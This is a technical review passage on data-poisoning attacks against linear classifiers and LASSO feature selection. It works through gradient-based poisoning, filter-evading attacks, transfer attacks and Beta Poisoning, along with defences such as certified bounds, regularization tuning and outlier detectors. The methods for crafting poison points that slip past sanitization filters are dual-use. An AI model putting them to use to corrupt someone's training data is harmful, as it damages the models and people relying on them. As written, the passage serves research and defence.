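If these are the actual training points, the clean model minimises $\mathcal W$, so any poisoning point that shifts the weights raises $\mathcal W$. Because $\mathcal W$ includes the penalty, part of the rise may come from larger weights rather than larger errors.

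The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal W}{\partial x_c}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\Big(x_j^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\Big)+\lambda\,r^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c},$$

where $r$ is the slope of the penalty. For LASSO, the optimality condition fixes this slope (the subgradient) at $r_k=c_k/\lambda$ even where the weight is zero, so Xiao and colleagues have only one direction to follow. A feature at 80% of the threshold, for example, has $r_k=0.8$.

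The derivatives of $w$ and $b$ come from differentiating the optimality conditions, as in Mei and Zhu's general method. For squared error the result is a linear system,

$$\begin{bmatrix}G+\lambda v&\mu\\ \mu^\top&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}=-\frac1n\begin{bmatrix}x_cw^\top+\big(f(x_c)-y_c\big)I\\ w^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $G$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the $n$ training points, including the poisoning point, and $\mu$ is the mean of those points. The matrix $v$ is zero for LASSO, the identity for ridge and $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net.

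### Weights that stay at zero

The system of Xiao and colleagues contains all $d$ features and treats every weight as free to change. This is exact for ridge but not for LASSO, where a feature strictly below the threshold stays below it after a small enough change in the data, so its weight stays at exactly zero. The exact derivative for LASSO solves the system for the selected features only and sets the rest to zero. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (Öllerer, Croux and Alfons, 2015) proved the matching result for the influence function, which inverts only the selected block of the matrix and is zero for unselected features.

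The exact derivative would be a poor guide for the attacker, however. If feature $l$ has weight zero, a small change to the poisoning point's value on that feature alters neither the model's prediction at that point nor the residual correlation of any selected feature, so the derivative is zero. An attacker who followed the exact gradient would never change the point's values on unselected features, although this is the most direct way to get those features selected.

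A small example shows the difference. Take eight clean points, two at each corner of the square $(\pm1,\pm1)$, with the first feature as the response. The model has no bias. The attacker adds a ninth point at $(0,q)$ with response 1, and $\lambda=2/9$. The LASSO solution is

$$w_1=0.75,\qquad w_2=\frac{\max(q-2,\,0)}{8+q^2}\quad(q\ge0).$$

Below $q=2$ the poisoning point has no effect on the second weight, $w_2$. At $q=4$ the useless second feature has a weight of 0.083. The exact derivative of $w_2$ at $q=1$ is zero, whereas the full system gives $1/9$. The second value is wrong, but it points towards the position where the feature enters the model.

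The choice of subgradient also affects the attack. In this example, $r_2=q/2$ below the threshold, and the attacker's entire slope at $q=1$ comes from the term $\lambda r_2\,\partial w_2/\partial q$, which is about 0.012. An attacker who set $r_k=0$ for every zero weight would get a slope of zero and would not move the point. The reimplementation in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) defines the subgradient this way.

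The full system breaks down when there are more features than training points, because $G$ then has no inverse. The PDF experiment avoids this problem because it has 114 features and 300 files.

### Moving several points

The 2012 SVM attack added points one at a time and never returned to the earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues start with all $q$ points in place and revisit each in turn:

1. Retrain on the clean data and all current poisoning points, starting the solver from the previous solution.
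2. Compute the gradient for one point and project $x_c+\nabla\mathcal W$ back into the permitted box. The direction $d$ runs from $x_c$ to this projected position.
3. Try the full step $d$, then ever smaller fractions of it, until $\mathcal W$ rises by a sufficient amount.
4. Go on to the next point. After a full round, stop if $\mathcal W$ has barely changed.

The printed acceptance test for this line search is the one for minimisation and would accept a step only if it lowered $\mathcal W$. For an attacker, the condition should be

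$$\mathcal W(x_c+\eta d)\ \ge\ \mathcal W(x_c)+\sigma\eta\lVert d\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the step and $\sigma$ a small positive constant.

Even the corrected search would stall in the nine-point example, because $\mathcal W$ is flat for $q$ below 2. This is less of an obstacle with many features, because the poisoning point moves along all of them at once. A gain from the selected features can keep the search going while the others change too.

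If features take only discrete values, such as keyword counts, the attacker cannot follow the gradient exactly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attacker take the features with the largest absolute gradients, change them one at a time in the direction the gradient indicates, retrain on each candidate and keep the one with the highest $\mathcal W$. The attacker repeats this until no change raises $\mathcal W$. The search can miss pairs of changes that help only when made together. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) instead treats categories as yes-or-no variables in a mixed-integer optimisation problem, and its heuristic produced stronger attacks than previous methods on two public data sets.

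### Malicious PDF files

The main experiment used malicious and harmless PDF files, with keyword counts as features. Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, and took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files. From the remaining files they drew five pairs of training and test sets, with 300 files in each training set and 5,000 in each test set, and averaged the results. They drew five more sets of 300 as substitute data for an attacker with limited knowledge.

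Without poisoning, all three methods misclassified about 2% of the test files. At a poison fraction of 20%, LASSO's error reached about 20%, and the errors of ridge and the elastic net were slightly lower. Randomly chosen training files with flipped labels did much less damage at the same poison fractions, so most of the effect came from optimising the points. Attackers who used the substitute sets did about as well as those who had the real training data.

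An error of 20% is serious for a malware detector, but causing it required adding 75 poisoning files to 300 clean ones. Far fewer poisoning files were enough to change the selected features.

### Measuring the change in selection

To compare the features chosen before and after poisoning, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, had designed for a different purpose. Kuncheva wanted to know whether repeated runs of a selection method on the same data agreed with each other. Counting shared features is not enough, because two large subsets overlap a good deal by chance. If each subset holds $k$ of $d$ features and they share $r$, the index is

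$$I=\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

The term $k^2/d$ is the overlap to expect from two random subsets. With 114 features and 30 selected, it is 7.9.

| Shared features out of 30 | Index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

The index reaches its lower limit of $-1$ only when each subset holds exactly half of all the features and they share none.

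Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by absolute weight and compared the top 30 and the top 50. For LASSO and the elastic net, the index fell close to zero at a poison fraction below 5%, or at most 15 added files. Ridge was more stable.

They concluded that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", but the index doesn't support so strong a claim. A value near zero shows that the features selected from poisoned data overlap with those selected from clean data no more than a random selection would, not that the attacker can decide which features are selected. A low index also doesn't always mean a bad model. When several keywords carry nearly the same information, LASSO may replace one with another with little loss of accuracy.

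Ranking by weight also puts LASSO at a disadvantage. If LASSO keeps fewer than 30 features, the rest of the top 30 is filled in arbitrary order with features tied at zero weight, whereas ridge rarely produces such ties.

### Whether sparsity is to blame

Xiao and colleagues explain LASSO's weaker performance in terms of bias and variance. Variance is the part of a model's error that comes from its sensitivity to the particular training sample, and bias is the part that remains on average over many samples. LASSO keeps few features, which lowers variance but raises bias. This helps against random noise, but they argue that poisoning pushes the data systematically in one direction and so adds to the bias, where a sparse method is already weak. They also suggest that ridge suffers less because it spreads its weight over more features, so each training point matters less.

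The evidence for this is weak because the difference in error was slight and came from five runs on one data set. They did not measure bias and variance separately, and left this for future work, along with the effect of the ratio of training examples to features.

The influence functions of Öllerer and colleagues partly test whether sparsity makes a method fragile. For a single feature with a true coefficient of 1.5, one added point has nearly the same effect on OLS, ridge and LASSO. The effect is unbounded in all three, because squared error doesn't limit the influence of a distant point. For a feature with a true coefficient of zero, LASSO is the more stable of the penalised methods, since a tiny amount of contamination leaves its weight at zero. Öllerer and colleagues conclude that the loss matters much more than the penalty. Their formulas describe very small amounts of contamination,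 so they can't show what happens at 5% or 20%, but they give no reason to expect sparsity alone to make a method fragile.

The same analysis holds $\lambda$ fixed. In practice, owners often choose $\lambda$ from the data, so poisoned data may also lead them to a bad value. Öllerer and colleagues left that effect to further research.

### Poisoning points as outliers

Frederickson and colleagues repeated the LASSO attack and asked how easy the added points were to spot. On two Gaussian classes with 50 clean points, one poisoning point (2% of the training set) lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. The optimised point lay on the edge of the box of permitted feature values. This is a problem for the attacker because many features have no natural limit, which makes the size of the box arbitrary. A wider box allows a more damaging point, but that point is easier to spot.

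They then attacked LASSO on emails from Spambase, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. For each data set, they mixed two poisoning points with 40 genuine examples and ranked all 42 using four standard outlier detectors. Three of the detectors, including one that simply measures the distance to the nearest clean example, gave the poisoning points the highest scores on every data set.

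An attacker can allow for this by subtracting a penalty from the objective,

$$\mathcal W'=\mathcal W-\phi\,\Lambda(x_c),$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how much the point stands out and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares. In the simplest version, $\Lambda$ is infinite once the point is further than a chosen distance from its nearest clean neighbour, and zero otherwise. The attacker then climbs as before but stops at that distance. With the distance set to 1, after rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, most of the new points no longer had the highest outlier scores.

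The attack was much weaker when it had to avoid detection. When the owner of the Gaussian data rejected points beyond a fixed distance from their neighbours, the best attack that passed this check lowered accuracy only to about 94%, whether the limit was 1, 3 or 5. However, a strict limit also rejects genuine new data when the source changes over time.

The results for real data come from two poisoning points per data set, and Spambase features can range up to 100% of the words in an email. The PDF experiment capped each keyword count at 20, which kept the poisoning points closer to the clean data, so the same detectors might have been less effective there.

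### Choosing which features to promote

An attacker who wants particular features in or out needs a different objective. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, let the attacker assign each coefficient to one of three groups, to suppress, to promote or to leave alone. The attacker then minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_k h_k\,(w_k-\nu_k)^2.$$

For a coefficient the attacker wants to leave unchanged, $\nu_k$ is its original value and $h_k$ is positive. For the others, $\nu_k$ is zero, and $h_k$ is positive to suppress the coefficient or negative to promote it. Like Mei and Zhu's attacker, this attacker sees the whole data set and edits existing examples within a budget, so there is no poison fraction to report.

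They deal with the kink in the LASSO penalty by replacing the problem with a smooth one. First they give each weight an upper bound $u_k$ on its absolute value and penalise the bounds:

$$\min_{w,u}\ \lVert y-Xw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_ku_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad-u_k\le w_k\le u_k.$$

At the optimum $u_k=\lvert w_k\rvert$, so this is still LASSO. They then drop the constraints and add $-\frac1t\sum_k\log(u_k^2-w_k^2)$ to the objective. This term rises to infinity as $w_k$ approaches either bound. As $t$ grows, its effect elsewhere fades and the solution approaches that of LASSO. The smooth problem has ordinary derivatives. For the responses they are

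$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y}=(X^\top X+D)^{-1}X^\top,\qquad D_{kk}=\frac{1}{t\,(u_k^2+w_k^2)}.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ determines which weights can move. For a selected feature, $D_{kk}$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. For an unselected one, $u_k$ and $w_k$ are both tiny, so $D_{kk}$ becomes very large and holds the weight in place. In the limit, this gives the exact LASSO derivative, but at any finite $t$ the unselected weights can still move a little, and those closest to the threshold move most. The attacker therefore gets a usable direction for features currently outside the model, whereas the system of Xiao and colleagues treats all features as equally free to move.

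The attack worked in every example tried. One used 60 gasoline samples, with light absorption at 401 wavelengths as features and octane rating as the response. The attacker wanted to suppress two important wavelengths, keep two others unchanged and promote any of the rest. After the edits, LASSO dropped the two targeted wavelengths or shrank their weights, and gave large weights to two wavelengths it had not selected before. The share of variance explained on test data fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

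The method extends to group LASSO, which selects or drops whole groups of features together. In a simulation with 30 sensors and four signal sources, Li and colleagues made the model miss one source and indicate another that did not exist. They describe the altered measurements as looking like ordinary noise, but the budget allowed changes of up to 1.5 per measurement, fifteen times the standard deviation of the noise.

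A third test used monthly ocean records to predict temperatures in Brazil, with a LASSO variant that selects both groups of features and single features within them. The edits shifted the largest coefficients from a patch of sea near the Brazilian coast to another location, which would have misled an analyst using the model to learn which part of the ocean matters. The share of variance explained fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

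These demonstrations show that an attacker can steer which features are selected, something Kuncheva's index could not show. Each is a single case in which the attacker had full access to the data, and none estimates how often the attack would succeed with a few added points.

### Attackers who cannot see the data

Deng and colleagues asked how much an attacker gains from seeing the training set. They compared a data-aware attacker, who sees it before choosing the poisoning points, with a data-oblivious attacker, who knows the exact distribution the data come from but not the sample. Either attacker succeeds by changing the set of selected features, even by a single feature.

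Their argument uses the LASSO threshold directly. Write the residual correlation as a sum, $a_k=\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))x_{ik}$, and let $T$ be the threshold it must reach. The attacker adds a point with the value 1 on feature $k$, zero on every other feature, and a response of $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of $a_k$. As long as the feature is out of the model, each such point raises $\lvert a_k\rvert$ by 1. About

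$$T-\lvert a_k\rvert$$

points are therefore enough to add the feature. No gradient is necessary, but the attacker has to know which irrelevant feature lies closest to the threshold.

In a Gaussian sample, each irrelevant feature has the same small, independent chance of coming close. With enough features, at least one almost certainly does. The data-aware attacker can find it by inspecting the data, while the data-oblivious attacker has to guess which one it is. Spreading the attack over many features does not help, because the absolute feature values in each poisoning point can sum to at most 1.

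The theorem states that for any number of poisoning points and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$ between 0 and 1, there is a Gaussian LASSO problem in which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds with a probability above $\varepsilon_1$, while a data-aware attacker succeeds with a probability of at least $\varepsilon_2$. The proof limits the data-oblivious attacker's chance with $k$ points to

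$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(T-2k)^2}{2(n+k)\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the features. The number of features does not appear in this bound, so adding irrelevant features helps only the attacker who can see them. (The corollary behind the bound needs a condition that the printed version leaves out, namely that the clean data do not already select a wrong feature. Without it, the bound fails when there are many features.)

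Their simulation had 300 examples and 500,000 features, which allows a rough estimate of how much seeing the data helps an attacker. With noise of standard deviation 1, the threshold is about 125. A typical irrelevant feature has a residual correlation of around 17 in either direction, but the largest among 500,000 is a little above 80. A data-aware attacker would therefore need to add about 40 points, or 12% of the resulting training set. An attacker who guesses both the feature and the sign would need about 125 on average, or 29%.

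Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only a random part of the data. On two medical data sets, each with thousands of genes and fewer than 200 patients, even half of the data was not enough to identify the weakest feature. On MNIST, where the features are pixels and the data are less noisy, the number of points needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

The theorem does not contradict the PDF experiment, even though attackers with substitute data did as well there as those with the real training set. Those attackers were data-oblivious in the terms of Deng and colleagues, and they knew the source only through 300 sampled files. But the theorem shows only that access to the training set helps the attacker on some problems. It relies on a huge number of interchangeable features, so that the weakest one differs from sample to sample. With 114 keywords, the features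 closest to the threshold are more likely to be the same in every sample from the source, and a substitute set would then reveal them.

The two papers also measured success differently. Xiao and colleagues averaged the error and the overlap of 30 or 50 features, with up to 75 poisoning points. An attacker can do well on these measures without finding the single weakest feature. Nobody has tested the PDF data under the stricter rules, so this explanation is an inference. It suggests that keeping the training data secret protects a study of thousands of genes better than a detector with a hundred features.

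A second theorem by Deng and colleagues concerns classification error. The true boundary is a random line through the origin of a plane, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones. A data-aware attacker can raise the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but a data-oblivious one only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, on average. The data-oblivious attacker here does not know where the boundary lies, though even a modest substitute data set would reveal it.

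## 2017 to 2025: how much damage a few per cent does to linear classifiers

In 2012, one added image raised an SVM's error to 15–20%, but the SVM had only 100 clean training images. Xiao and colleagues trained on 300 PDF files. Neither group removed suspicious points before training, and both kept the regularization constant fixed however many poisoning points they added. Later studies dropped these simplifications. With more data and a good filter for suspicious points, image classifiers lost little accuracy even at high poison fractions, but text classifiers did much worse. An attack designed to evade such filters raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with about 3% poisoned data.

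### A ceiling on the damage

Gradient ascent finds only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an approximate upper bound that covers all attackers. In its setting, the model's owner discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining data. The attacker sees the clean data and knows how the outlier filter works.

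The filter compares each point with the centroid, or mean, of its labelled class. A sphere test rejects points too far from that centroid in any direction. A slab test rejects points too far from it along the line between the two class centroids. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of points that pass both tests, and let $\varepsilon=p/n$ be the number of added points per clean point. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 is a poison fraction of 2.9%, and 0.3 is a fraction of 23%.

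If the model does not overfit, its test loss is close to its average loss on the clean training points. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the poisoning points can only give a larger number. Training minimises this larger number. The attacker can therefore achieve at most about

$$M=\max_{\mathcal D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\ \min_\theta\ \frac1n\Big[\sum_{\mathcal D_{\mathrm{tr}}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{\mathcal D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

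This is still a nested problem, but both levels now share one objective, which makes it far easier than the attacker's original problem. Swapping the maximum and the minimum can only raise the value. For a fixed model, the attacker's best choice is then to put every poisoning point at the one permitted position with the highest loss:

$$M\le\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\mathcal D_{\mathrm{tr}}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

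The function $U$ is convex in $\theta$ whatever the shape of $\mathcal F$, and its value at any $\theta$ is a bound on $M$. To minimise it, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the worst permitted point for the current model and adjust the model to reduce the loss, which does not require the implicit gradient. The points they find form an actual attack. If the poison cannot influence the filter, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound as the number of points grows.

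"Certified" is a somewhat stronger word than the method justifies. The derivation assumes that training and test loss agree, and that the filter removes no clean points that matter. The method also requires the clean data, so an owner can use it to compare filters at the design stage but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown origin.

An example with one feature shows when the bound is informative. Half the clean points are positives at $+1$ and half are negatives at $-1$. The classifier is $f(x)=wx$ with hinge loss, no bias and no penalty, and the filter accepts any point within a distance $r$ of its class centroid, where $r>1$. One of the most damaging points the filter accepts is a positive at $1-r$, on the wrong side of the boundary. If $\varepsilon(r-1)<1$, the bound is $\varepsilon r$, and no attack can make the model misclassify any clean point. Once $\varepsilon(r-1)$ exceeds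 1, an attacker can turn $w$ negative by putting all the poisoning points at $1-r$, and the model then misclassifies every clean point.

With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the change occurs at $r\approx34$. At $r=30$ the bound is 0.90 even though the attacker can do no harm, because all of that loss comes from the poisoning points. At $r=40$ the same number of points reverses the classifier. The effect depends on the number of poisoning points multiplied by the maximum distance the filter allows, relative to the gap between the classes.

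### Images and film reviews

Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear SVMs on two image data sets and two text data sets. The image data sets were the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and Dogfish, Koh and Liang's task of telling dogs from fish, with 2,048 features from a frozen neural network. The main text data set was IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative using 89,527 word features.

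| Data | Clean training examples | Centroids in the filter | Poison fraction | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | true | 23% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | true | 23% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | true | 2.9% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | estimated from poisoned data | 23% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | estimated from poisoned data | 23% | 1% | 22% |

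The 4% in the first two rows is the highest error that any tested attack caused. The certified limits on the error are 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. They follow from the bound on the average hinge loss. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 allows at most 7% errors.

The strongest attack placed most of its points close to a single position at the edge of the permitted region, much as in the one-feature example. Gradient ascent on the test loss, as used in the 2012 and 2015 attacks, did clearly worse under the same filter and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Label flipping was also too weak. Mei and Zhu had claimed in print that their attack problem was convex, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was incorrect.

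These results don't separate the benefit of the filter from the benefit of more data. The MNIST training set was 130 times larger than the one in 2012, and the comparison of attacks always included the filter. Either change could account for much of the improvement.

The IMDB result shows that a large training set is not enough to protect a classifier. There are almost twice as many reviews as MNIST images, and the filter used the true centroids, yet 750 added reviews nearly doubled the error. Most words do not indicate whether a review is positive. Each such word gives the attacker another direction in which to move, which enlarges the permitted region without moving the two classes apart. In the terms of the example, this makes $r$ large compared with the gap.

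Text also restricts the attacker, because word counts must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues had to round their IMDB solutions with a heuristic, and the resulting attack stayed well below the computed bound, so the true worst case may be higher than 23%. A spam data set built from Enron emails, with 4,137 training messages and 5,166 words, was also easier to attack than the images.

### When poison moves the filter

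No real owner knows the true centroids, and one who estimates them from the training set includes the poisoning points in the estimate. The last two rows of the table show the effect. The attacker places a large group of points to move one centroid away from its true position. This rotates the line between the centroids, so the slab test accepts points far outside the original limits, and the sphere test alone does not stop them.

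At a poison fraction of 23%, MNIST went from nearly unbreakable to 40% error. But the attacker needs many poisoned points to move a centroid. At poison fractions of 4.8% or less, the highest training loss on MNIST was 0.12, and Steinhardt and colleagues still considered both image data sets safe. The bound is also less dependable in this setting, because the permitted region now depends on the attack and the problem loses the structure that made the attack and the bound match.

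### Attacks that plan for the filter

Besides using the sphere and slab tests, an owner can reject points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, or points that fit badly into the main directions of variation in the data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks against all these kinds of filter, again with linear classifiers on the Enron and IMDB data.

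The filters defeated earlier attacks that did not account for them. Similarly, Frederickson and colleagues found that ordinary outlier detectors ranked the optimised points against LASSO as the most suspicious. The new attacks place the poisoning points near one another, so that no single point looks isolated, and include the filters' tests among the constraints of the attacker's optimisation. Solving this problem exactly takes too much computation, so Koh, Steinhardt and Liang approximated it in three ways, using influence functions, the minimax bound of 2017 and the KKT conditions.

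Adding poisoning points equal to 3% of the clean points (2.9% of the combined total) raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Enron, that meant adding about 124 emails to 4,137. These are the strongest results for a low poison fraction on linear classifiers with realistic amounts of data. They show that the small training set used in 2012 was not the only reason a few points could do so much harm.

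The loss function deserves a good share of the blame. Suppose that a learner could directly minimise the number of training errors. The best clean model makes some fraction $e$ of errors on $n$ clean points, and in the worst case it also misclassifies all $\varepsilon n$ poisoning points. The learner's own model makes no more errors than that in total, so its error on the clean points is at most

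$$e+\varepsilon.$$

For Enron this would be about 6% on the clean training data, compared with the 24% the attack achieved on test data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang make this argument in a footnote. Learners use the hinge loss because minimising errors directly is computationally intractable in general. But the hinge loss is unbounded, so a few distant points can outweigh many clean ones, which is why Biggio and colleagues proposed bounded losses in 2014.

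Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, consider the 2018 algorithm too computationally demanding for many practical settings. This is a problem for researchers who want to test many models, but it offers little protection against an attacker with one target and plenty of time.

### Poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

All these attackers know the clean training data. Xiao and colleagues had already found that a substitute data set worked almost as well on PDF files, but their attacker still knew the learning algorithm. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, by Demontis and colleagues, the attacker knows neither the training data nor the type of model. The attacker trains a surrogate, or stand-in, model on data from the same source, computes poisoning points against it and injects them into the unknown target's training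 set.

A linear approximation identifies what decides the outcome. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoning point for the surrogate, and $g$ the same gradient for the target. If the attacker moves the point a distance $s$ along $\hat g$, the target's loss rises by about

$$s\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=s\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The attacker can influence $\varphi$ by choosing a surrogate that resembles the target. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attack has half the effect it would have with full knowledge. The length $\lVert g\rVert$ depends on the target alone and measures how vulnerable it is to begin with. The approximation holds for small moves, whereas poisoning points often travel a long way, so Demontis and colleagues checked it by experiment.

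The experiments used 500 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9 for training, plus at most 125 poisoning points, which made up 20% of the combined set. The attacker tuned these points on 1,000 validation images, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The experiments compared strongly and weakly regularized versions of four learners (linear SVM, RBF SVM, logistic regression and a ridge classifier). For the linear SVM, $C=0.01$ gave strong regularization and $C=100$ gave weak regularization.

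When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack did more damage to the weakly regularized version of all four learners, and each difference was statistically significant. In a second experiment, the classifier had to recognise one of six well-known people after training on 300 photographs of them. There the difference was significant for three of the learners but not for logistic regression.

The best surrogate for poisoning was generally regularized about as strongly as the target, because the two then had similar gradients. Strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception and transferred better to linear targets in general. On the photographs, whether a surrogate was strongly or weakly regularized made no significant difference to how well its points transferred, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

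In some cases the transferred points harmed the target more than points computed directly against it. A perfect attacker would not do worse with more information, so the direct attack must have stopped at a poor local maximum. Attacking a smoother surrogate can lead to a better maximum.

Random forests were quite robust to poisoning points computed against other models. Neural networks were too when the surrogate was linear and strongly regularized. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit an odd point without changing their predictions elsewhere, which a linear classifier cannot do.

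When the SVM was weakly regularized, the optimized poisoning digits hardly differed from the images they started as, so the attack was close to plain label flipping. Poisoning a strongly regularized SVM required large, visible changes to the images before they had much effect. Stronger regularization may therefore make poison easier to spot, although this experiment included no filter.

### What regularization can absorb

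The worked SVM example from 2012 shows how regularization limits a poisoning point, and where it stops helping. With $C=1$, a poisoning point at height $q$ tilted the boundary to $x_1=qx_2$. If we repeat the calculation for $C$ between 0.5 and 1 and moderate $q$, the weights are $w=(1,-Cq)$ and the boundary is

$$x_1=Cq\,x_2.$$

Halving $C$ from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves the tilt, but lowering it further has no effect. Below 0.5, every clean point's dual weight is also at the ceiling $C$, so the clean points and the poisoning point lose influence at the same rate, and the boundary stays at $x_1=\tfrac q2x_2$ (with the bias at zero, one of several equally good choices). Strong regularization prevents one point from gaining more weight than the others, but it cannot remove the influence that comes from the point's position and its share of the data.

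An owner who wants this protection has to choose the constant well. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that earlier attacks exaggerated the damage because they held it fixed, whereas owners commonly tune it. They let the owner keep a small trusted validation set and modelled the contest as

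$$\min_\lambda\ \max_{\mathcal D_p}\ \mathcal W(\mathcal D_{\mathrm{val}},\theta^\star),$$

where $\theta^\star$ is the model trained on the poisoned data with penalty $\tfrac12e^\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. Because of the exponential, $\lambda=3$ multiplies the usual ridge penalty by about 20. Both sides follow gradients of the same validation loss. The attacker moves the poisoning points uphill while the owner moves $\lambda$ downhill.

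In the order written here, the owner chooses $\lambda$ first and the attacker responds, which favours the attacker. If both sides solved their problems exactly, an owner who tuned $\lambda$ after the poison arrived would do at least as well. Gradient steps find only approximate solutions, so this is not guaranteed in the experiments.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways to set $\lambda$ in logistic regression on three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and dogs and fish from Koh and Liang's dataset.

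| Choice of $\lambda$ | Error without poison | Error as the poison fraction grows |
|---|---|---|
| Very small constant | low | rises sharply |
| Constant tuned by cross-validation on clean data | low | rises sharply |
| Very large constant | clearly higher, because the model underfits | rises only slightly |
| Learned on the trusted validation set | as low as with clean tuning | rises, then levels off near the large constant's error |

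The learned constant grew with the number of poisoning points, so the penalty became stronger when it was most useful. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that it recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. They reached the same conclusion in a later paper for LASSO-type penalties and for neural networks. In neural networks, a separate constant for each layer can help further because the attack affects the later layers more.

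This weakens the 2015 results on PDF files, for which Xiao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed. An owner who retuned it on trusted data would probably have lost less. The 2021 experiments did not include the PDF files or measure which features a model selects. The later paper, however, confirms that regularization stabilises feature selection under attack.

The remedy depends on the trusted data. An owner without any must tune $\lambda$ on data that includes the poison, so the poisoned examples affect the value chosen. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider a small clean set realistic because an owner can often verify a few sources, but they warn that a poor one limits the model's performance. The filters of Steinhardt and colleagues also depended on clean data. Their two tests protected MNIST when they used the true centroids but failed when they used poisoned ones.

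According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the 2018 study of filters suggests that stronger regularization can in some cases make outlier detectors less effective, plausibly because the model also fits clean data less closely and high loss is no longer a reliable sign of poison. Strong regularization helps when there is no filter, because it limits the effect of the extreme points an attacker can then use. An attacker who must pass a filter already uses ordinary-looking points. An owner who uses both defences should therefore tune them together.

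### Beta Poisoning

Cinà and colleagues argued in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) that an attacker may not need to solve the nested (bilevel) optimisation problem to poison a linear classifier. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, looks for points as typical as possible of one class and labels them as the other. Gulciftci and Gursoy describe the procedure in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025).

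The attacker draws $k$ examples of the target class, called prototypes, and builds the poisoning point as a weighted sum of them,

$$x_p=\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_i x_i,$$

clipped to the permitted range. A kernel density estimate, which is high where many examples of the class lie close together, scores how typical the point is. Gradient ascent on the coefficients $\beta_i$ raises this score until it stops changing.

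The finished point lies near the middle of the target class. A linear classifier cannot separate a small region in the middle of a class from the rest, so it can fit the mislabelled points only by misclassifying part of the class around them. The attack still uses a gradient, but it is the gradient of a density rather than of a trained model.

Beta Poisoning takes less time than the gradient attack because it never trains the classifier and searches over $k$ coefficients instead of, say, the 784 pixels of a digit. Cinà and colleagues reported that it did damage comparable to that of nested attacks, and sometimes greater, with much less computation. Gulciftci and Gursoy describe the attack as most effective against linear models.

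The shortcut makes the attack easier to detect because the poisoning points resemble one another and gather in a predictable place. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four detectors around this pattern and tested them at a poison rate of 20%, on the MNIST digits 4 and 6 and on aeroplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged points that are poison, and recall is the share of poison points that the detector flags.

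| Detector | Points it flags | MNIST precision / recall | CIFAR-10 precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | those unusually close to their neighbours | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Neighbourhood labels | those whose nearer and wider neighbourhoods have different majority labels | 0.545 / 1.00 | 0.619 / 0.98 |
| Clustering | the group closest to the opposite class's mean | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.952 / 1.00 |
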